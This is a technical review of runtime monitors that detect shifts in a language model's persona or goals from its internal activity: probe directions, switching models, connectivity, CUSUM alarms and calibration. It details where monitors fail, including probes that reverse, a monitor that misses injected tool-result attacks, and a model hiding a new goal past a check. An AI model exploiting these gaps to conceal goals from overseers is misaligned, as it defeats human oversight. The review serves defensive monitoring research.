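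Scores also moved when there was no reason to suspect a new mode. When Martorell and Bianchi asked a model to rate its own happiness, the score at the start of its answer typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from the score at the start of its reply to the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the score just as far. A monitor that read the score only at the start of a reply could therefore raise an alarm because of an unusual question. Averaging over the whole reply would probably help. The result also affects the repeated-question test, because internal activity during the test questions may differ from activity in the conversation.

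A fixed direction also has to be built for a known target. If a switch moves average activity by a distance D, at an angle θ to the direction, the score changes by D cos θ. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so a direction built to detect flattery would register less than 2% of the size of an unrelated change. Broad directions, such as the Assistant Axis, are less vulnerable to this problem.

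Even when the target is known, the direction found for it can depend on the wording of the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) looked for a direction that indicates whether a model is processing a test or an ordinary request. He combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, keeping the tasks identical. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, so a monitor built with one pair of wordings would register about 37% of a change along the direction found with another.

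Averaging directions from several wordings should help. If each direction combines a shared part with an independent part, a cosine of 0.37 between two directions means that each has a cosine of about 0.61 with the shared part. Averaging ten would raise this to about 0.92. But the shared part may still reflect the format of the text, as in Devbunova's experiment. Noël found that directions carrying no information about testing reproduced much of the published scores.

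Truth directions have similar limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding instructions to judge correctness changes the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. A direction could also do no better than chance on statements that required counting more than two items in a list.

### When a direction reverses

The most serious objection to fixed directions is that their meaning can change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers, gave the model each question once with "Yes" and once with "No," and recorded the residual stream while it processed the answer. They then used logistic regression to find the direction that best separated factual answers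 from false ones.

To measure how well the direction worked at later points, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is an answer's score along the direction, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. The sum runs over all questions. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do.

In the first experiment, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers followed. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions also fell from 99% to 11.8%, so the "factuality" direction may only have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give.

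Lampinen and colleagues therefore found a new direction that separated factual answers from false ones both in ordinary use and on opposite day. They then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both conversations, the margin for general factual questions stayed about the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", became negative.

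Gemma's answers changed too:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

A lie detector based on this direction would have failed, because it would have rated Gemma's new claims as factual. The reversal could help detect mode switches, but only if someone adds questions with known answers to a copy of the conversation. A monitor that read the direction during ordinary replies might detect no change, because Gemma's early denials of consciousness and its later claims to be conscious would both score as factual.

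Gemma had written neither of the replayed conversations. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as similar as possible, the direction reversed in much the same way. Researchers can therefore test a detector by replaying one script to many models. But a transcript in which the assistant appears to change can also produce the internal signs of a switch in a model that wrote none of it.

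In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious. The direction flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. This is not a mode switch, so a monitor using this direction would raise false alarms.

Stories changed the margin much less than the conversation did. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed it, and a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma changed it somewhat more. Playing a part therefore seems to matter more than reading about the subject, which fits the researchers' view that the changes reflect role-play and not a lasting change in what the model "believes." In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back, though it stayed negative.

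Larger models changed more, with a somewhat weaker effect in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly none in the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of its context. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation, so the other tests would have been largely uninformative. The evidence for reversals in realistic conversations therefore comes from one model family and a few conversations.

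A reversal could also mean that an operator who responds to an alarm by steering the model back makes its behavior worse. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma's activity in one direction made it more likely to answer "Yes." After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely.

A truth direction can also fail to register a change of persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompts and examples reliably made models adopt historical characters without much change in the models' scores on truth directions. This may be compatible with the findings of Lampinen and colleagues, who saw reversals on the subject of the conversation but not on general facts.

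### Would connectivity avoid this problem?

The margin is closely related to connectivity. If we label factual answers +1 and false answers −1, the covariance between the labels and the scores equals the margin divided by twice the number of questions. A reversal is therefore a change in how the labels and scores vary together, and it could happen without changing the average score of all the answers.

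Suppose one unit in Gemma responded to claims of being conscious, and another responded to whatever the model currently treated as factual. Their correlation would be negative early in the conversation and positive later, so connectivity could reveal the reversal without labeled questions. It is unknown whether Gemma contains such a pair. Even if it does, the assistant's claims might vary too little within each stage to estimate the correlation if it only denies being conscious at first and only claims to be later. The method would also need a signal that registers direction, unlike the output lengths that Li and colleagues record.

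A connectivity detector doesn't need a direction to keep its meaning, but it does assume that correlations measured in ordinary conversations are a suitable baseline for new ones. Role-play changes what a fixed direction represents, and it could also make this baseline unsuitable. The two-sided argument might change the correlations at every turn, and a replayed transcript might change them as much as a real conversation would. A connectivity detector would not rate a false claim as true, but only because it can't identify what has changed.

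### Inferring hidden states

The hidden Markov model described earlier gives each state its own average activity and correlations. A switching dynamical system moves between states in the same way, but gives each state its own rule for how activity changes from one step to the next:

zₜ₊₁ = Aₖzₜ + bₖ + εₜ, with εₜ ~ N(0, Σₖ), when sₜ = k

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and zₜ is a short list of numbers that summarizes the model's activity at that step. The matrix Aₖ determines how the current activity carries over to the next step, bₖ is a constant offset, and εₜ is noise with covariance matrix Σₖ.

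*On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) defines the full model as one in which z is also hidden and the recorded activity is a noisy function of z. Studies of language models usually compute z directly from the recordings, which gives a simpler model called a Markov switching model.

Modeling how activity changes from one step to the next can reveal switches that averages and correlations miss. Suppose a unit's activity follows zₜ₊₁ = 0.9zₜ + noise in one state and zₜ₊₁ = −0.9zₜ + noise in another. Its mean and variance are the same in both states, but its activity drifts slowly in the first and jumps between high and low in the second. The matrices Σₖ also contain correlations between units, so a switching model can use connectivity as one of several signals.

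Researchers fit the model with a procedure called expectation-maximization:

1. Start with a guess for all the parameters.
2. Use the whole sequence to compute the probability of each state at each step.
3. For each state, fit A and b by regression, giving each step a weight equal to that probability. Then update the noise and transition probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters settle.

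Fitting a latent-state model takes a lot of data. A model with four states and 40 numbers per step has 9,852 free parameters, not counting the starting probabilities. Each additional state adds 2,460 parameters for its dynamics and noise, so at 40 numbers per sentence, it would take 62 sentences just to have as many readings as new parameters. Researchers therefore pool many texts. The need for so much data also makes it hard to learn an unfamiliar mode from the one conversation in which it appears.

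### Regimes in reasoning and misinformation

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a switching model to the final layer's activity at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 reasoning texts from eight language models. They first reduced the activity to 40 principal components, which captured about half the variance. A four-state switching model predicted the next sentence's activity with an R² of about 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule. They interpret the states as phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or putting together an answer.

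Their second experiment is closer to a mode switch. They gave Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B misleading prompts at set points in texts of about 50 sentences, on subjects such as vaccination and conspiracy theories. At each step, they measured the probability the model assigned to a false claim being true. In most texts, this probability stayed near 0 or moved sharply to near 1. They fitted a model with three states, which they describe as factual, transitional and misinformation-adopting. The misleading prompts greatly raised the probability of moving into the misinformation-adopting state.

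The fitted model predicted whether Llama 2 would end up accepting the claim with an accuracy of 0.88, and whether Gemma would with an accuracy of 0.85. Simpler methods did worse, but the size of the gap is unclear because their accuracy is 0.62 to 0.78 in the paper's text and 0.52 to 0.68 in a table. Neither set of baselines appears to include a fixed direction for belief in the claim, which would be the natural comparison. Accepting one claim over 50 sentences is also a much narrower change than a lasting change of persona or goal.

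The fitted dynamics did not transfer well between language models. Carson and Reisizadeh trained a switching model on Llama 2 70B solving math problems, and its R² was 0.73 on Llama 2 70B but 0.48 on Mistral 7B solving similar problems. An operator would probably have to fit a new switching model for each language model.

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues studied whether training a model to reason changes its hidden states. They compared four ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning, taking one reading of the hidden states per sentence. They reduced each reading with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that learns a compact representation in which neighboring steps lie close together.

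On math problems that both versions of Qwen2.5-14B solved, a state lasted an average of 2.9 sentences in the ordinary version and 8.7 in the reasoning version. The states partly matched recognizable stages. In the smallest model, for example, one state contained 78% of the sentences in which the model dealt with uncertainty. Moving between these states resembles an agent's move from planning to debugging, which does not count as a mode switch. A persona that lasted 500 sentences would include dozens of these states.

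To test whether the states depended on the order of the sentences, the researchers shuffled the sentences before fitting. On one set of math problems, the average state duration in the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. The switching model had predicted activity better than a single linear rule, but after shuffling it predicted worse. The difference between ordinary and reasoning models remained when they trained CEBRA without neighboring pairs, and also when they removed a setting that favored long-lasting states.

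They also pushed an ordinary model's activity, every 20 tokens, toward the state most likely to come next in the reasoning version. They tested this on problems that the ordinary model had failed in all eight attempts. With the intervention, the smallest model solved 60% of one such set in at least one of eight new attempts.

This result is weaker than it looks because the comparison figure of zero comes from selecting problems the model had already failed eight times in a row. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row, but it also has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight new attempts without help. A fair comparison would give the unassisted model eight new attempts too.

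### Do the fitted states exist?

A switching model can fit well even if the language model has no discrete states. Suppose activity follows a smooth curve. Two straight lines, one for each half, will fit it better than a single line, and swapping them will make the fit much worse. Harrasse and colleagues ran a similar swap, applying each state's rule at the wrong steps, and predictions became much less accurate. This drop in accuracy shows that the rules differ, but not that there is a sharp boundary between the states.

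Shuffling also can't distinguish discrete states from gradual change, because it destroys both. A stronger test would generate artificial sequences from a smoothly changing system with the same autocorrelation as the real data, then fit switching models to them. If this also produced several states, finding several in the real data would be weak evidence of discrete switching.

The number of states chosen can also affect the result. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with surplus states can describe the data exactly as well as the true one while making the states seem shorter. For example, a state that continues with probability 0.9 lasts ten steps on average. If we split it into two identical copies and choose between them at random at each step, each copy continues with probability 0.45 and lasts 1.8 steps on average.

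Their results for Qwen2.5-14B on math problems show why the number of states matters. When they chose this number separately for each version, the average probability of staying in a state was 0.81 in the ordinary version and 0.75 in the reasoning version. When they used five states for both, the order reversed, with 0.74 in the ordinary version and 0.82 in the reasoning version. Other settings may have contributed, but an alarm based on how long states last could depend heavily on the number of states.

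The method is also difficult to use in a live conversation, because the usual fitting procedure uses later text to decide which state the model was in earlier. For their live intervention, Harrasse and colleagues instead assigned each reading to the state with the nearest average activity. A monitor that did this would be a first-order detector, even though the states came from a switching model. A monitor could keep the dynamics by updating the state probabilities from past text alone, but it would lose some accuracy.

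### A composite measure in GPT-2

Ugail and Howard combined synchrony and the persistence of fluctuations in GPT-2 medium into a score, which they compared across five conditions. They used the same reasoning prompts, which asked for proofs, explanations and plans, in every condition except repetition. To damage the model, they either removed 12 of the 16 heads from each of the last four layers or added noise to those layers' weights.

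The table shows how many standard deviations each condition's average score fell below the average for ordinary reasoning. The published statistics are inconsistent, so the table also gives the differences implied by the averages and standard errors.

| Condition compared with reasoning | Reported difference | Difference implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sampling | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Repetition | 0.90 | 2.9 |
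| Heads removed | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.58 | 0.7 |

Neither difference from a damaged model was statistically significant. Scores also overlapped across conditions, which Ugail and Howard interpret as continuous variation rather than jumps between discrete states.

The design makes it impossible to separate the effect of the model's condition from the effect of its text. All the recordings came from the first half of the network, while the damage was in the last four layers. Later layers can affect earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes. The recorded layers had the same weights in all five conditions, so any difference in their activity must have come from the prompt or the generated text. Feeding the same text through the damaged and undamaged models would have produced identical recordings.

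The text may still have reflected a real difference in mode, but the conditions also differed in how repetitive and random the words were, so a program that counted repeated words might have separated them just as well. With only the two earliest recorded layers, the model with missing heads scored higher than the undamaged one (0.44 compared with 0.20), so the score does not reliably measure how well a model is working.

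### Comparing the detectors

The methods differ most in what an operator must know beforehand and how much text each reading takes.

| | Fixed direction | Switching model | Composite score | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Position along a chosen direction | How activity changes between steps | Synchrony and persistence | Correlations between units |
| Labels needed | Examples of both modes | None for fitting, but people must interpret the states | None, but the score is relative to a set of runs | None, but it needs ordinary conversations as a baseline |
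| Text per reading | One token | One sentence, after fitting on many texts | 256 tokens | Roughly 256 tokens |
| Known failures | Varies with wording and can reverse | Can find states in smooth change | Can reflect repetition and randomness in the text | Reacts to topic, turns and sampling error |
| Evidence on long contexts | Conversations of 10 to 15 turns and some coding sessions | Reasoning texts, some of about 50 sentences | None | None for mode switches |

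A fixed direction is the best starting point for detecting a switch that an operator expects, because it reacts quickly and people can check what it measures. Connectivity has a better chance with unfamiliar switches, but researchers should compare it there with a large set of directions, not just one. They could build directions for nine kinds of switch, then test those directions and the connectivity detector on a tenth kind. The nine directions might still react to the tenth kind, since many different characters move a model away from its usual position on the Assistant Axis.

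A switching model already includes correlations, so researchers could test what connectivity adds by comparing two versions of the model. They could fit one version in which the noise correlations are the same in every state and another in which they can differ, leaving everything else free to vary in both. With four states and 40 numbers per step, the second version has 2,340 more parameters. If the second version detected no more switches in new conversations than the first, changes in the noise correlations would add nothing to detection beyond what averages, variances and dynamics already provide.

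The scripts from Lampinen and colleagues would be a useful further test. The conversation about consciousness and the story about a conscious model share a subject, but the model plays the part itself only in the conversation. The strongest result for connectivity would be a detector that raised an alarm in the conversation but not in the story or the two-sided argument. That detector would also have to catch unfamiliar switches that the directions and the simpler switching model missed at the same false-alarm rate.

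## From a change score to a runtime alarm

A runtime monitor has to test for a switch while the conversation is still going on, using only the tokens so far, whereas a researcher with a finished transcript can try every possible split and compare the tokens on either side. The monitor also has to repeat the test every few tokens, perhaps hundreds of times in a session, and each test is another chance to raise a false alarm.

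### Adding up the evidence

The best-known method for this is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. It needs two probability distributions for the readings, p₀ for the old mode and p₁ for the new one. It works as follows:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. At each token, divide the probability of the reading under p₁ by its probability under p₀, and take the natural logarithm.
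3. Add the result to the score. If the score is now negative, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

With Sₜ as the score at token t and xₜ as the reading, the rule is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)])

In the invented example of heads A and B, the heads agree on 50% of tokens before the switch and 90% after it. Each agreement therefore adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the score, and each disagreement subtracts 1.61. Before the switch the score loses 0.51 per token on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After the switch it gains 0.37 per token on average. Without the reset, 1,000 tokens in the old mode would leave the score at about −511, and it would then take about 1,400 tokens in the new mode to bring it back to zero.

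*Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection* (Xie, Xie and Moustakides, 2018) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal when the readings are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. Neither condition would hold for a detector of unfamiliar mode switches.

### How long an alarm takes

The average run length is the expected number of tokens before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of tokens between a switch and its alarm. Raising the threshold increases both, and for CUSUM they are related approximately by:

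delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per token

The information per token is the average amount that a token from the new mode adds to the score, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is 0.37 nats for A and B. If their correlation rose only to 0.3, the information per token would be about 0.05 nats.

Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 tokens, and each token after the switch provides 0.05 nats of evidence. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, and dividing that by 0.05 gives a delay of about 230 tokens.

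This figure assumes that the operator already knows which heads will change and how. Otherwise the detector has to estimate the new pattern from a window of tokens in the new mode. Xie and colleagues propose a version of CUSUM that scores each reading against a pattern estimated from the w readings that follow it. This keeps the estimate independent of the reading but delays every alarm by w readings. The table adds a window of 256 tokens and assumes that false alarms occur at random times.

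| Average run length (tokens) | 10,000-token sessions with a false alarm | Delay (tokens) | Delay with the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 184 | 440 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 230 | 486 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 276 | 532 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 322 | 578 |

The delay grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so making them ten times rarer adds only 46 tokens. The window adds more than that in every row of the table. An agent can delete a directory in far fewer than 486 tokens, so a connectivity alarm of this kind would often come too late to prevent the first harmful action.

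A small change may never trigger an alarm. Li and Li (2019), in *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks*, compare covariance matrices within a moving window. If the window fills with readings from the new mode before an alarm, it again contains only one mode, and the detector will probably miss the switch. For a window of 100 readings and an average run length of about 5,000, their formula requires a change of at least 19% of the original matrix's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

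If 1,024 heads were uncorrelated and then only A and B became correlated, at 0.8, the change would be 3.5%. About 29 separate pairs would have to change that much to reach 19%. Widespread changes are much easier to detect. In Li and Li's simulations of 1,000 series, a correlation of 0.6 among all the series triggered an alarm in about three readings.

Testing every pair separately would catch A and B. But with half a million pairs, a 256-token window and a test every 64 tokens, limiting expected false alarms to one per 100,000 tokens would require a cutoff of about 0.37 for each correlation. A rise to 0.3 in a single pair would therefore usually go undetected.

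Li and Li also ran their detector on brain scans of two people. They used the first 200 images of each scan for calibration, and the alarms came 87 and 45 images later. Li and Li interpret the alarms as real changes in the brain's networks. But they had no independent record of a change, and such early alarms could also mean that 200 images were too few to calibrate a detector meant to give one false alarm in 5,000.

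### Theory and practice in detecting hallucinations

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested this theory on 2,700 texts generated by language models. People had marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the texts contained at least one. The detectors received 33 measurements per token, including text statistics and the probabilities the generating model had assigned to its words.

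He estimated that each hallucinated token provided 3.5 nats of evidence. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible average delay would then be 1.3 tokens. His best detector, a small neural network whose output he fed into CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the onsets. When he counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the averages were between 56 and 66 tokens.

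Most of the shortfall came from the network's score, which captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats. With 0.78 nats, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half of what he observed. The observed delay was longer partly because the scores at neighboring tokens were highly correlated, with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.94. Connectivity estimates from overlapping windows would also be strongly autocorrelated, so the delays in the table are probably too short.

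The false-alarm rate was also far too high for monitoring long sessions. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 100 false alarms.

One of Itkin's side results supports second-order signals. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM based on changes in the covariance of the measurements caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best detector that scored each token separately. The gain appeared only for open-weight models. Covariance also includes the variance of each measurement, so the experiment doesn't show that correlations helped. The result is still encouraging for the three-detector comparison proposed earlier.

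### False alarms over a whole session

Suppose a monitor tests 200 independent windows in a session, each with a 1% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one false alarm in an unchanged session is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

So 87% of unchanged sessions would trigger an alarm. Overlap lowers this figure because windows that share tokens tend to raise false alarms together. With a 256-token window and a stride of 64, taking every fourth window leaves 50 that don't overlap. If their readings were independent, these alone would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of unchanged sessions. The true figure should therefore lie between 39% and 87%, which is still far too high, although lasting similarities between distant windows could lower it further.

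Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that the false-positive rate per test does not determine the rate per session when the dependence between tests is unknown. In this example, the rate per session could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. An operator can instead calibrate on whole sessions by recording the highest score in each of many sessions without a mode switch, then setting the threshold so that only the accepted share of those scores exceeds it.

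Gao calculates that at least 59 independent sessions are needed for 95% confidence that at most 5% of new unchanged sessions will trigger an alarm. By the same formula, lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 sessions. For a connectivity detector, these would have to be full-length sessions of the kind it will monitor, and thousands of windows from a few sessions would not replace them.

Gao also audited monitors that read the activations of language models. In the most striking failure, a monitor had to predict whether an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B would carry out malicious instructions in the tool results it read. One version had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful run scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 successful attacks. Another version, calibrated for 10% false alarms,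 had a false alarm rate of 18.7% on the test cases.

The sample was small, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 successful attacks in advance. Results were better on a separate set of high-stakes requests, where adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting. Internal signals can therefore help, but a high AUROC for connectivity would not be enough to justify an alarm. Researchers would have to report how many switches the alarm caught at a threshold fixed beforehand.

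### When switches are rare

Even a well-calibrated monitor will mostly raise false alarms if switches are rare. Suppose a harmful switch happens in one session out of 1,000, and the monitor catches 90% of switches while flagging 1% of unchanged sessions. In a million sessions it would produce:

| | Switch | No switch |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Alarms | 900 | 9,990 |

Only about 8% of the alarms (900 of 10,890) would be true. The operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.09% per session, without losing sensitivity, for half of the alarms to be true. Certifying a limit of 0.1% by Gao's method would take 2,995 unchanged sessions.

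This calculation counts only harmful switches. A detector that also reacted to harmless role-play or to a move from planning to debugging would do worse, even if it was right each time that something inside the model had changed.

### Long contexts and changing workloads

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that a monitor can fail on long inputs because of how it combines readings. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on attacks placed among large amounts of code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because the harmful passage was a small part of the text. A probe that summed the highest single-token scores missed none, but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

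The probe that the Gemini researchers selected scored each prompt by its highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it had been trained only on short ones. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

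In a connectivity detector, averaging over a whole session would also hide a late switch, while using only the most extreme window would produce more extreme values by chance in longer sessions. Windows of moderate length, with a threshold calibrated on long sessions, seem the best compromise, but a ten-token window is far too short to estimate a correlation reliably.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent probe on long agent sessions. The probe is a small network, trained on more than a million labeled passages, that reads one layer of Reflection AI's Beam model at every token. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text.

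The network's first alarm came during the first harmful passage in 56% of 2,828 sessions with harmful content, after that passage in 28% and before it in 10%. It raised no alarm in the other 6%. Training the network on one label per session, rather than on labels for each passage, made it slightly better at identifying harmful sessions but much worse at locating the harm within them. Training a connectivity detector only on whether a session contained a switch could cause the same problem.

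The false-alarm rate also depended on the type of work. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions from real deployments and 0.56% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions. Connectivity changes with topic and turn length, so the false-alarm rate of a connectivity alarm could vary at least as much. An operator should check the rate separately for each major use before relying on an overall average.

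### Betting on an unfamiliar change

Alfano and colleagues knew what kind of harm they wanted to detect. To detect an unfamiliar mode switch, a monitor must be able to change what it looks for, but searching for new patterns during a session normally creates more false alarms. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these extra false alarms with a method based on betting.

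Before each new observation, the monitor uses the earlier ones to choose a function f that should have higher values if the data have changed. It then bets that f will be higher for the new observation than for a calibration set of ordinary data. The difference is the return r, and the monitor's wealth M follows:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ)

Here λ is the size of the bet, and the 1 added to Mₜ₋₁ is a new stake on a change that might begin now. If nothing has changed, the bets don't gain on average, however f is chosen. The monitor can therefore adapt freely, and raising an alarm when M reaches 1,000 gives an average run length of at least about 1,000 observations. This guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, though 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

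Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes written by an AI system before and after a known model update. Adaptive monitors detected the changes in the clinical notes substantially faster than fixed ones at the same nominal false-alarm rate. In the restaurant test, the share of reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A fixed monitor built to detect mentions of ambiance was still slow, because the sentences chosen to define its direction poorly matched the actual change.

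A connectivity detector could use the same method to learn which correlations had changed. However, the guarantee requires independent observations, so windows can't overlap, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens contains only 39 separate windows of 256. For an average run length of 100,000 tokens, or about 391 windows, a monitor starting from nothing would need at least eight windows (about 2,000 tokens) to raise an alarm, because the method's limits on bet size let each bet at most double the money at stake. Learning to detect an unknown switch in this way would therefore work better for a lasting change of persona than for a brief harmful action.

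### Computing costs, access and updates

Correlating 1,024 heads takes little memory as well as little computation. The running totals for all 523,776 pairs take about 2 MB per conversation, and the last 256 readings of every head take another 1 MB. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B stores about 1.3 GB of keys and values for 10,000 tokens.

Some parts of the system would need much more memory:

- **Baselines:** A mean and standard deviation for every pair at each of 153 window positions take about 640 MB. All conversations can share them, but a million-token context would need about 65 GB unless neighboring positions used the same baseline.
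- **Smaller units:** With 16,384 features per layer instead of heads, the correlations for a single layer would take more than 500 MB per conversation.
- **Records:** Saving all 153 matrices from a 10,000-token conversation takes about 320 MB. Saving the heads' original readings takes 41 MB, and researchers can compute the matrices from them later.

Getting the readings out of the model also takes time. In Gao's test, capturing one layer slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by less than 0.1%. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues' complete monitoring system reduced Beam's output of tokens per second by 4.8% when the probe shared a graphics processor with the model, and by 0.6% when the probe had its own. In the shared setup, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Both tests involved reading a single layer, while a detector of correlations between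 heads throughout the model would have to read every layer.

All of this requires access to the model's internal activity. A company that runs the model on its own computers has this access, but a customer who uses the model over the internet usually receives only text. The customer could feed the transcript to a model with public weights and measure connectivity there. Replayed conversations changed a truth direction in Gemma, so this might work. But it would measure how another model responds to the text, and it could not reveal a hidden goal that left no trace in the transcript.

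A model update can also make a monitor unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, updated the models and tested the same probes again. The table shows how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Probes with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights with less precision | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices | 43% |
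| The same kind of fine-tuning on a less precise model | 54% |

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. Duan also repaired the old probes in all 111 cases that needed it, without new labels, by adjusting the updated model's activations to match the original's.

Duan did not test connectivity, but fine-tuning could easily change which heads vary together. After every update, an operator should rerun a fixed set of ordinary conversations, compute new baselines and set the threshold again. Someone would have to check that those conversations contained no switches, but wouldn't need to label them passage by passage. The operator would also need to test the detector on conversations with confirmed switches, because a recalibrated detector could have the right false-alarm rate and still miss every switch.

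### Responding to an uncertain alarm

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes three possible responses to an alarm: stopping the output, running a stronger monitor, or referring the case to a person. If only 8% of alarms are true, stopping the output would interrupt about 11 sessions without a switch for every session with one. Intervention can do harm even when a monitor ranks cases well. Gao cites earlier work in which agents succeeded less often once a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could intervene.

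Logging is the safest first response. The log should include the heads' activity from well before the alarm, because the switch may have happened hundreds of tokens earlier. Li and Li similarly raise the alarm first, then go back through the data to estimate when the change occurred.

An alarm could trigger a second monitor that is too expensive to run all the time. The Gemini researchers let a probe decide the clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. For mode switches, the second monitor could be the repeated-question test, run in a copy of the conversation.

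Suppose the second monitor also catches 90% of switches and flags 1% of unchanged sessions, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. Requiring both monitors to flag a session would raise the share of true alarms from 8% to 89%, but would lower the share of switches caught to 81%. If both monitors reacted to the same pasted document or change of topic, their errors would not be independent. If the second monitor ruled out only half of the first's false alarms, only 14% of the remaining alarms would be true. The second monitor should therefore use different evidence, such as the model's answers or actions.

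People could review the alarms that both monitors raise, along with a random sample of those the second monitor dismisses. The sample matters because a model hiding a new goal could pass the repeated-question test, causing the second monitor to dismiss a correct alarm. During a review, the agent could continue reading files and drafting text, but the software could hold payments, deletions and outgoing messages until someone approves them.
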